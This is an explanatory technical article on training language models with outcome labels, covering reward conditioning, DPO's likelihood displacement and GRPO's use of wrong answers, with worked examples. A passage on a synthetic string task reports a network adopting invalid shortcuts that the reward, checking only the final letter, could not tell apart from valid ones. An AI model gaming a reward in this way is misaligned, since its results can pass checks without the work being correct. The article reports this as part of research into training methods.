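# Training a model on desired outcomes: reward conditioning, Decision Transformers and learning from rejected responses without penalising them

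## What is being trained, and the terms needed

Outcome-conditioned training is a family of methods for improving a machine-learning model with feedback. Developers label each recorded response by how good it was and train the model to predict the response from the prompt and the label. When they use the model, they supply the label for a good outcome. Researchers first developed the idea for video games and simulated robots, under names such as upside-down reinforcement learning and the Decision Transformer. They later applied it to language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

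A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing, and further training turns it into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides this further training into instruction tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning on people's judgements, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Outcome-conditioned methods are mainly alternatives to the usual preference fine-tuning techniques, although they can use test results as labels just as well as human ratings.

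### Two answers to one prompt

Suppose a user writes that they are panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One answer recommends a few rounds of practice and some sleep, and tells the user to stop overthinking. Another acknowledges the stress and suggests practising once and picking the one or two points that matter most. Lambert uses these answers to illustrate a difference in style. If raters choose the second, warmer answer, the two form a preference pair, which is two responses to the same prompt with one marked as preferred and the other as rejected.

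The preferred answer has a fairly obvious use, which is to train the model to produce more like it. For the rejected answer, a developer has more choice and can discard it, keep it but count it less, lower its probability, or keep it at full weight under a label that marks it as bad. The curt answer is on topic, grammatical and partly good advice, so discarding it loses some information, and lowering its probability may discourage those qualities as well as the curtness.

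### The policy and its loss

A policy is a rule that gives each possible response or action a probability in each situation. For a language model the situation is the prompt $x$, the response is $y$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of that response. The model predicts one token at a time, so the probability of a whole response is a product over its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_i \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

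The logarithm of this product is the log-likelihood of the response. If a response has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its probability is 0.01 and its log-likelihood is about −4.6. Ordinary training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which here is the negative of the log-likelihood, about 4.6. Lowering the loss raises the probability of the recorded tokens. The probabilities of all possible tokens at each position add up to one, so the combined probability of the alternatives falls, even though training hasn't singled out any particular response to avoid.

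### Rewards, returns and advantages

A reward is a number that says how good a response or action was. People can give it directly, a test can give it (a program either passes or fails), or a reward model can, which is a model trained to predict how people would score a response. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the reward model behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the reward model $r$ learned from every pair in the ranking, with the loss

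$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ a function that turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero between two scores means that a rater is equally likely to choose either response; a difference of one means about a 73% chance for the higher-scoring response.

The loss depends only on differences between these scores, so their zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted them so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero. Labels computed from the scores also inherit noise from the human judgements behind them, since the labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

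The pairwise loss requires two responses to the same prompt, but much feedback covers only one. For example, a user might give a thumbs-down to the only answer they saw, or a program might fail an automatic test. Responses rated individually like this are called unpaired data.

Games and robot tasks run over many steps, each with a situation (the state), an action and a reward. The return is the sum of all the rewards in the record, and the return-to-go is the sum from a given step to the end. With rewards of 2, 0 and 5, the return is 7, and the returns-to-go at the three steps are 7, 5 and 5. Some definitions shrink later rewards by a discount factor. *RLinf-VLA* (2025), a paper on training robot models, includes this factor, but *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) omits it.

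The advantage measures how much better an action is than what the policy is expected to achieve in the same situation. In the notation of *RLinf-VLA*,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the policy, and $Q(s,a)$ the expected return if the policy takes over only after action $a$. An answer that scores 5 has an advantage of +3 on a hard prompt where the policy averages 2, and of −3 on an easy prompt where it averages 8. Labels made from rewards and labels made from advantages can thus grade the same answer in opposite ways.

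In chatbot training, an episode usually has only one step. Ouyang and colleagues treat each exchange as an episode with one prompt, one response and one score from the reward model. Reward, return and return-to-go are then the same number, ignoring any extra penalties along the way.

### RLHF with PPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the method that dominates preference fine-tuning, and in its classic form it has three steps. Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that labelers had written, using about 13,000 prompts. They then trained the reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts. In the last step the model generated its own responses to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updated the policy. The objective, as *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) writes it, is to maximise

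$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the model before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. Code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has risen or fallen by 20% relative to the policy that generated the response. The same code subtracts the batch average from the advantages before each update, so some tokens have negative advantages even in a batch of decent answers. A negative gradient is an update that directly lowers the probability of a given response.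 Direct preference optimisation (DPO) produces one from preference pairs without a separate reward model.

The approach worked well enough to become standard. Labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But it is also cumbersome, as Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, because PPO needs four large models at once (the policy, its reference, the reward model, and a model that estimates values), and these have to exchange data throughout training.

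### Filtering, weighting and labelling

The alternatives that Hu and colleagues tested keep the ordinary cross-entropy loss and change only how the reward $R(x,y)$ enters it. Filtered fine-tuning trains on the responses judged good and discards the rest:

$$L_{\text{filter}} = \begin{cases} -\log \pi(y \mid x) & \text{if } R(x,y) > t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Weighted regression trains on everything and lets better responses count more:

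$$L_{\text{weighted}} = -\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\tau\big)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The threshold $t$ determines how much data is kept, and $\tau$ determines how steeply the weight rises with the reward. Hu and colleagues rescaled the rewards to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, then set $t$ to 0 and $\tau$ to 5. Their filter therefore dropped every response with a below-average reward. The weighting was mild by comparison, giving a response one standard deviation above the average a weight of 1.22 and a response one standard deviation below it a weight of 0.82. A larger $\tau$ would bring the weighted method close to plain imitation of the whole dataset, and with a very small $\tau$ only the best few responses would have any influence.

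Weighted regression uses exponential weights, which are never negative, so it never directly pushes down the probability of a rejected answer. It still trains the model to imitate the curt reply, but less strongly than the warm one. The curt reply becomes relatively less likely because the warm one gains more.

Conditional training leaves the weights alone and adds an input. Every response carries an outcome label $c$, which can be a special token, a number or a sentence, and the loss is ordinary next-token training with the label in view:

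$$L_{\text{cond}} = -\log \pi(y \mid x, c)$$

The curt reply has full weight in the loss, and training makes it more likely when the label for a bad answer is present. No term in the loss makes it less likely under the label for a good answer, so any difference in the model's behaviour between the two labels has to come from the different responses it is trained on under each.

### Where the idea came from

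Peters and Schaal used weighted regression for policy search in 2007. Conditioning on a label came later, appearing separately in text generation and reinforcement learning in 2019.

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) at Salesforce trained CTRL, a language model with 1.63 billion parameters, on 140 gigabytes of text. Each sequence began with a control code giving its source, and product reviews also carried their star rating. When asked for a review with a rating of 5.0, the model wrote one calling a hair product the best the reviewer had tried, and for a rating of 1.0 it described a flimsy phone case. The loss was the conditional one above, but the rating measured the quality of the product, whereas a label in preference training measures the quality of the response itself. A request for 1.0 therefore produced a review of a bad product, which could still be a good review.

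Reinforcement learning methods usually predict rewards and then choose the actions with the best predictions. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed making the reward an input, as a command to obtain a given amount of reward within a given time. Any stretch of past behaviour is then a correct example of how to obey a command to obtain the reward it earned in the time it took. A single record of 1,000 steps contains about half a million such stretches. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a working algorithm. In its simplest form, the algorithm takes all recorded stretches that began in the current situation and earned the desired return in the desired number of steps, and calculates what fraction of them began with a given action. A neural network replaces this calculation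 where exact matches are rare. The method comfortably beat two established algorithms on a shooting game, did worse than one of them on a lunar-landing task, and was slow on a balancing task.

Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, reached nearly the same method in the same month from a different starting point, and their derivation shows how it relates to weighted regression. Let $Z$ be the return of a record, and let $p_{\mu}$ describe the records and returns that the old policy produces. The best new distribution within a fixed KL distance of the old one has the form

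$$p^{*}(\text{record}, Z) \propto p_{\mu}(\text{record}, Z)\,\exp(Z/\tau)$$

One way to use this formula is to weight each record by the exponential, which gives weighted regression. The other is to split the distribution into the probability of a return and the probability of a record given its return. The exponential depends only on $Z$, so it makes higher returns more probable but doesn't change the probability of a record given its return. The model can then train on all records at equal weight, and the preference for high returns applies only when somebody chooses which $Z$ to request. A significant gap remained between the paper's results and those of the best reinforcement learning methods of the time, as its authors conceded.

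The Decision Transformer of 2021 joined the two lines by feeding returns-to-go, states and actions to the kind of network that underlies language models. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that upside-down methods had been most successful when used this way on fixed datasets. In 2022 and 2023 researchers applied the idea to language models trained on feedback. Hu and colleagues put the reward model's score in the prompt of an 8-billion-parameter model and found that this worked better than filtering or weighting, with about 12.3% of the computing that PPO needed. It is less clear how the method compared with PPO in quality, because they describe it as better in their abstract and comparable in their introduction.

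### The procedure

All of these methods follow the same four steps.

1. **Label.** The developer collects responses, good and bad, and attaches to each an outcome label from a human rating, a test or a reward model. Scores from a reward model need rescaling first, because their zero point and range are arbitrary.

2. **Train.** The model learns to predict each response from the prompt and the label. The label is an input, and only the tokens of the response count in the loss.

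3. **Request.** At use, the developer supplies the label for the desired result, the requested outcome, in the same format as in training. Hu and colleagues asked one trained model how to improve time management under three different scores. At 5 it gave a list of practical steps, at 0 it replied with a question, and at −5 it produced an unrelated request for Python code.

4. **Check.** The developer requests several different outcomes and measures what comes back, because a network can learn to ignore the label. Srivastava and colleagues got very inconsistent results when they merely appended the desired return to the other inputs, and Kumar and colleagues likewise did substantially better with a network in which the requested value multiplies the internal signals. After changing their own design in a similar way, Srivastava and colleagues varied the request to one lunar-landing agent and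 found a correlation of about 0.98 between the returns they asked for and the returns they got, though some other agents failed to produce very low returns on command.

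## What happens when training pushes a rejected response down

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs without generating new responses. Each update pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down. The downward push often lowers the probability of the preferred response too, and it can make the model more likely to produce unwanted answers. However, reinforcement learning on mathematics also pushes down the probability of failed answers, and there it seems to help.

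### The DPO loss

DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF with PPO. As the RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* explains, the best possible policy for that objective has a closed form:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

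The reward model's loss depends only on score differences, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the policy in place of $\pi^{*}$ then turns that loss into a loss on the policy itself:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The quantity $\Delta$ measures how far training has widened the gap between the two log-likelihoods. The gradient of the loss is

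$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

A training step moves against this gradient, so it raises the log-likelihood of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$ with equal weight. The factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ is 0.5 at the start of training and shrinks as the gap widens.

Suppose both responses begin with a log-likelihood of −40, and training moves the preferred one to −35 and the rejected one to −65. The gap is then 30, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05. If training instead moves them to −45 and −75, the gap and the loss are the same, although the preferred response is now about 150 times less likely than before training. This happens because the loss depends only on the gap. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) points out that several other preference losses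 share this property. It uses the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred response's probability.

### Where the removed probability goes

If both responses become less likely, others must become more likely, and a single token position is enough to show which ones. The network gives each possible token $k$ a score $z_k$, called its logit, and the token's probability is $\pi_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_i e^{z_i}$. The log-probability of token $j$ depends on the logits as follows:

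$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_j}{\partial z_k} = \begin{cases} 1 - \pi_k & \text{if } k = j \\ -\pi_k & \text{if } k \neq j \end{cases}$$

A step of size $\eta$ that lowers $\log \pi_j$ therefore makes these changes:

$$z_j \leftarrow z_j - \eta(1 - \pi_j), \qquad z_k \leftarrow z_k + \eta\,\pi_k \quad (k \neq j)$$

When training pushes one token down, every other token's logit rises in proportion to that other token's probability. For example, if options A to D have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes D down with a step size of 1, D's logit falls by 0.99 and the other three rise by 0.70, 0.20 and 0.09. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its logit's change gives 1.410, 0.244, 0.098 and 0.004. Dividing these by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.803, 0.139, 0.056 and 0.002.

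| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After pushing D down once | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| After pushing D down twice | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.0004 |

D loses only 0.008 in the first step because it had very little probability to begin with. A gains 0.10, nearly all of it from B and C. B's logit rises, but B still loses probability because A's logit rises more and probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. For a very small step, an option gains probability only if its current probability is above $\sum_i \pi_i^2 - \pi_j$, which here is 0.53.

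Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They use it to explain why running DPO for too long on responses from another source makes even the desired outputs less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that builds on their work, also links the effect to models repeating themselves after DPO.

DPO also pushes the preferred response up at the same time, and at a single position this would be enough to keep its probability from falling. If B were preferred and D rejected, the two updates would change the logits of A and C by equal and opposite amounts, which cancel, and B would rise from 0.20 to 0.41. But real responses diverge after a few tokens. After that, the model predicts each response's tokens from different preceding text, so the two updates no longer cancel. The network also uses the same weights for every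 prediction, so an update to one can shift others. The four-option example leaves out this sharing, which matters a good deal.

### Likelihood displacement in experiments

Several groups had reported falling probabilities for preferred responses before anyone had a settled explanation. One proposal concerned the usual order of training. Developers often fine-tune a model on the preferred responses first and then use the result as the reference model. If the preferred responses were exactly like samples from that model, their average change in log-likelihood would be

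$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) \leq 0$$

Any change to the model would then lower it, whichever loss function was used. *MaPPO* (2025), which proposes a variant of DPO, credits an argument of this kind to Rafailov and colleagues, who concluded that the fall was inevitable.

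Razin and colleagues tested a setting with most of the suspected causes removed. Each prompt contained a statement and asked the model whether it agreed, and each answer was a single token. After a round of ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, repeating this ten times for each model and pair of answers. The preferred token's probability still fell by at least 0.21 in every case. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. Models trained without the initial fine-tuning gave similar results, so that step can't be the whole cause.

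The fall in the preferred response's probability was sometimes harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, but this probability moved to lower-case "yes" and to versions with a space in front. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if probability moves to equally good responses, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, such as answers with the opposite meaning.

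They trace the bad cases to the way a model represents words. Each token has an output vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the model's internal state. When DPO trains on a pair of one-token responses, it moves the internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. The more closely another token's vector aligns with that direction, the more its logit rises.

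Pushing a rejected response down can favour a response with the opposite meaning, as an invented two-dimensional example shows. Suppose "No" is the preferred response and "Never" the rejected one. The first coordinate represents agreement and the second emphasis, with "No" at (−1, 0), "Never" at (−1.5, 1) and "Yes" at (1, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives the direction (0.5, −1), whose inner product is −1.75 with "Never", −0.5 with "No" and 0.5 with "Yes". Moving the internal state in this direction favours "No" over "Never", as intended, but favours "Yes" over both, because the subtraction removes most of the negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share.

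For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, which they call CHES. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal states over the preferred and rejected responses, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

A high score means that the model represents the preferred and rejected responses in a pair similarly. To test the score, the researchers ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, groups with higher scores always showed larger falls in the preferred responses' log-likelihood. In the lowest-scoring groups, the preferred responses became more likely. Earlier work had suggested the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other as a warning sign, but it did not predict the falls.

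Their most worrying result comes from safety training. They had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model marked which responses were refusals, and a refusal counted as preferred over a response that complied. If both were of the same type, a reward model chose between them. Although DPO on these pairs was meant only to make the models refuse, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out test prompts.

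Both models already refused most of the time, so more than 70% of the pairs compared one refusal with another. Training on these pairs made the rejected refusal less likely, even though it was a good response, and also lowered the probability of much of what the preferred refusal shared with it. The same thing happened in the example of preferring "No" over "Never", but here it affected whole responses. Razin and colleagues found a similar drop when they trained only on pairs of two compliant answers.

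Developers have used DPO successfully to make models better at following instructions, and Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign in that setting. Refusals are a harder case because the main alternative to refusing is giving the harmful answer.

### Remedies within DPO

A common repair adds the ordinary training loss on the preferred response, with a weight $\alpha$:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi(y_w \mid x)$$

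The loss now depends on the preferred response's own probability as well as on the gap. In the refusal experiments, this was enough to prevent the drop. However, Razin and colleagues got higher refusal rates by leaving the loss unchanged and keeping only the 5% of pairs whose responses were least alike by a length-adjusted version of their score. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more, so the filter has to discard at least 85% of the comparisons. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled responses from many models caused no displacement, which suggests that collecting clearly different responses from the start would avoid much of that waste.

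DPO-Positive, the method used to train the Smaug models, deals with pairs of responses that are nearly identical. For example, two solutions might differ only in one wrong digit. DPO pushes the probability of the identical words after that digit up in the preferred solution and down in the rejected one, but a simplified analysis shows that their probability in the preferred solution falls. DPO-Positive adds a penalty that applies when the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, the method can make the upward push as much as 50 times stronger.

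Some variants weaken or remove the downward push. *MaPPO* softens it using prior knowledge about the responses. SPPO, which trains on a model's own samples, removes it and relies on pushing good responses up harder than bad ones. Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the push but change the optimiser. They find that negative gradients make errors grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply, and their optimiser damps this growth by slightly perturbing the output layer at each update. It improved DPO on three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. A later section describes reward-augmented DPO, which keeps the DPO loss but puts target scores in the prompts.

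### GRPO and training on wrong answers alone

Reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning also pushes responses down, mostly with an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is a simplified PPO that needs no model to estimate values. For each prompt the current model writes a group of $G$ responses, and a program gives each a reward $R_i$, typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The advantage of response $i$, in the notation of Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, is

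$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If two of eight attempts are correct, each of their tokens gets an advantage of +1.73, and each token in the six failures gets −0.58. The advantages always sum to zero across the responses in a group, so roughly half of the training pressure pushes responses down. If every attempt in a group succeeds or every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. GRPO also keeps PPO's limit on the size of each update and usually includes a KL penalty.

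In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH benchmark, with eight attempts per problem. One run used only the correct attempts and raised their probability, and another used only the wrong attempts and lowered theirs. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Pass@1 reflects ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 shows how many problems the model can still solve given 256 attempts.

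| | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

The model that never trained on a correct answer scored within a point of PPO on MATH at the first attempt, and its score with 256 attempts (pass@256) did not drop. Training on correct answers alone raised accuracy almost as much but lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points, because the model settled on a narrower set of solutions. The AIME figures are less reliable because that test has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points.

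These results depend on the model's existing ability. Before training, it could already solve 97% of the MATH problems within 256 attempts, so pushing down wrong solutions shifted probability to correct ones it could already produce. A second model, Qwen3-4B, showed the same pattern. It scores 94.5% on MATH in thinking mode, and Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode switched off. Training on wrong answers alone raised its score to 94.0%, about level with GRPO, while training on correct answers alone brought no improvement. Both models come from the Qwen family, which is known for strong mathematical reasoning, and weaker models may respond differently.

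A developer can also weight the two signals unequally. Zhu and colleagues kept the penalties at full strength and gave correct answers a tenth of their usual weight. This matched PPO's score of 76.6 on MATH with one attempt and beat PPO at every larger number of attempts. Other developers shift rewards of 0 and 1 to −0.1 and 0.9, which makes the upward push nine times stronger than the downward one. Developers don't seem to agree yet on which signal should be stronger.

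GRPO also has a displacement problem. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* finds that for most questions, correct answers gain more probability from training on correct attempts only than from GRPO. One example asks how many odd primes there are below 30. A failed attempt lists all the primes correctly but stops its list of odd numbers at 27, so it misses 29 and answers eight instead of nine. GRPO penalises every token in that attempt, including the correct steps, which appear in successful attempts too.

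The thesis's remedy identifies such tokens in advance from the model's internal states and reduces or removes their penalty. Across five combinations of model and training data, this raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 0.8 to 2.4 points over plain GRPO, although some individual benchmarks got worse. Removing all the penalties, by training on correct attempts only, did worse on the one model for which the thesis reports it, averaging 39.8 compared with 41.1 for GRPO and 41.9 for the selective version. These differences are small, but they are consistent with Zhu and colleagues' view that failed attempts contain something useful.

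### GRPO against discarding the failures

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) compares GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model only on its own successful attempts. Both methods used the same prompts, final-answer reward and KL penalty, with four attempts per prompt. The results are averages over three runs.

The task was artificial, and a program could check every step. A small network, trained from scratch, had to shorten a string of letters to a single target letter using known rules, such as replacing "dff" with "b". On the harder problems, the step-by-step solution didn't fit in the 256 tokens allowed, so the network needed shortcuts that combined several rules. Some shortcuts were valid, and others broke the rules but happened to end on the right letter. The reward checked only the format and the final letter, so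 it didn't distinguish between them.

Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then levelled off. GRPO kept improving and ended well ahead, with the largest lead on the hardest problems. Before this training, the network had solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. The network tried many shortcuts under both methods. Most were invalid under rejection fine-tuning, but under GRPO it came to use mainly valid ones.

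Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference with a short calculation. Suppose that $n$ of the $G$ attempts at a prompt succeed, and that some feature, such as a particular invalid shortcut, appears in $k^{+}$ of the successes and $k^{-}$ of the failures. Adding up the GRPO advantages of the attempts that contain the feature gives

$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^{+}}{n} - \frac{k^{-}}{G-n}\right)$$

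Whether GRPO makes a feature more or less likely depends on whether the feature is more common among successes or failures. Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and both failures. The shortcut's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so GRPO makes it less likely. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the successes, one of which contains the shortcut, so it makes the shortcut more likely.

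The paper also proves that the two methods would move the model in the same direction with unlimited samples and very small steps. The gap appears because real training repeatedly imitates small batches, including any flaws in the successful attempts. Comparing these with a failed attempt helps expose those flaws.

This is fairly strong evidence against discarding failures, at least on tasks where a wrong method can reach a right answer, but it comes from a small artificial setting. The paper's follow-up with Qwen3-4B, on simplifying logical circuits, confirmed that GRPO finds valid shortcuts but did not include rejection fine-tuning. The study also didn't test training on labelled failures, so it doesn't show whether training has to make failures less likely for a model to benefit from them.

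### Fresh samples and fixed datasets

DPO usually pushes down a fixed set of rejected responses, some of which may come from another model or an older version of the current one. GRPO pushes down responses that the current model has just written. The logit formula is the same in both cases, but its effect depends on how likely the rejected option was.

A response that a model has just sampled consists mainly of tokens it gave a fair probability. If the wrong option in the earlier example is A, at 0.70, then pushing it down with a step size of 1 changes the four probabilities to 0.60, 0.28, 0.11 and 0.012. Every alternative gains, and the distribution becomes flatter. This fits the finding by Zhu and colleagues that a model trained on wrong answers kept nearly all of its original variety. A response from another source is more likely to contain tokens like D, which the model gives a probability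 of 1% or less, and pushing those down concentrates probability on the tokens that were already most likely.

Sampling also limits how often the harmful kind of push occurs. D would come up in only one sample in a hundred, so its average effect is a hundredth of the one in the table. In the gradient that Zhu and colleagues derive, the logits change by

$$\text{wrong token } j:\ -\pi_j(1-\pi_j), \qquad \text{any other token } k:\ +\pi_j\,\pi_k$$

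up to a constant. This is the squeezing formula multiplied by $\pi_j$. They regard the second term as an advantage, because it passes probability to the alternatives that the model already finds plausible. With a fixed dataset the factor $\pi_j$ is missing, and a rejected response gets its push on every pass through the data, however rarely the model would produce it.

With fresh sampling, the penalties also end by themselves, because a mistake the model no longer makes doesn't appear among its samples. DPO relies on the factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ to reduce the penalty, and this factor shrinks slowly. When the gap $\Delta$ is 30 and $\beta = 0.1$, the rejected response has become about ten trillion times less likely relative to the preferred one than it was under the reference model, but the factor is still 0.047, about a tenth of its starting value. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*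 (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes squeezing to these "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already considers unlikely. It treats the oversized push on them as a fault that developers can regulate rather than a flaw in preference training itself.

Sampling responses from the model being trained does not guarantee safety, however. Razin and colleagues sampled refusal pairs from the same models they trained, and DPO still made those models refuse less. The pairs stayed fixed during training, but the two responses in each pair were also too similar, and newer samples from a model that nearly always refuses would be just as similar. When Zhu and colleagues trained only on wrong answers, performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates. The decline did not occur when they included correct answers at a tenth of their usual weight.

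## How conditioning on the outcome uses a bad response without penalising it

DPO and GRPO lower the probability of a rejected response, while conditional training raises its probability under a label that marks it as bad. Whether this helps when the user asks for a good response depends on how much training under the bad label affects the model's behaviour under the good one.

### The loss and its ideal result

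The loss, as before, is the negative log-probability of a response $y$ given the prompt $x$ and its outcome label $c$:

$$L_{\text{cond}} = -\log \pi(y \mid x, c)$$

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, analyse this loss for simulated robots, with the return as the label. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, use it for language models, with whole sentences of feedback as the labels.

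To see what perfect training would produce, let $\mu(y \mid x)$ be the share of each response in the data for a prompt, and let $p(c \mid x, y)$ be the chance that the response earns the label $c$. This chance often lies somewhere between 0 and 1, because raters disagree. The average loss on the prompt is then

$$\sum_c \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\, p(c \mid x, y)\,\big[-\log \pi(y \mid x, c)\big]$$

For each label, this sum is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the actual shares of the responses among the examples with that label. Bayes' rule gives those shares:

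$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x, c) = \frac{\mu(y \mid x)\, p(c \mid x, y)}{\sum_{y'} \mu(y' \mid x)\, p(c \mid x, y')}$$

The ideal result is therefore the data distribution multiplied by each response's chance of earning the label, then normalised. The developer doesn't have to calculate that chance, because training needs only the labels that the responses received.

Luo and colleagues point out that the ideal result doesn't depend on how often each label occurs. A developer with far more bad responses than good ones can therefore balance the two without changing that result, as long as the mix of responses within each label stays the same. But if a label never occurs with a prompt, the denominator is zero and the formula doesn't determine what the model should do when someone requests that label.

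### An example with three responses

Suppose a dataset contains 100 responses to one prompt: 50 copies of A, 30 of B and 20 of C. Raters call A good 20% of the time, B 60% and C 90%.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Chance of a good rating | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | |
| Share of the data with a good rating | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
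| Share of the data with a bad rating | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Ideal probability under the good label | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| Ideal probability under the bad label | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

The last two rows are the two rows above them, each divided by its total. C has better ratings than B, but B is more common, and the two happen to tie under the good label. Conditioning on a label reproduces the mix of responses that received it rather than picking out the best one. This difference is discussed in a later section.

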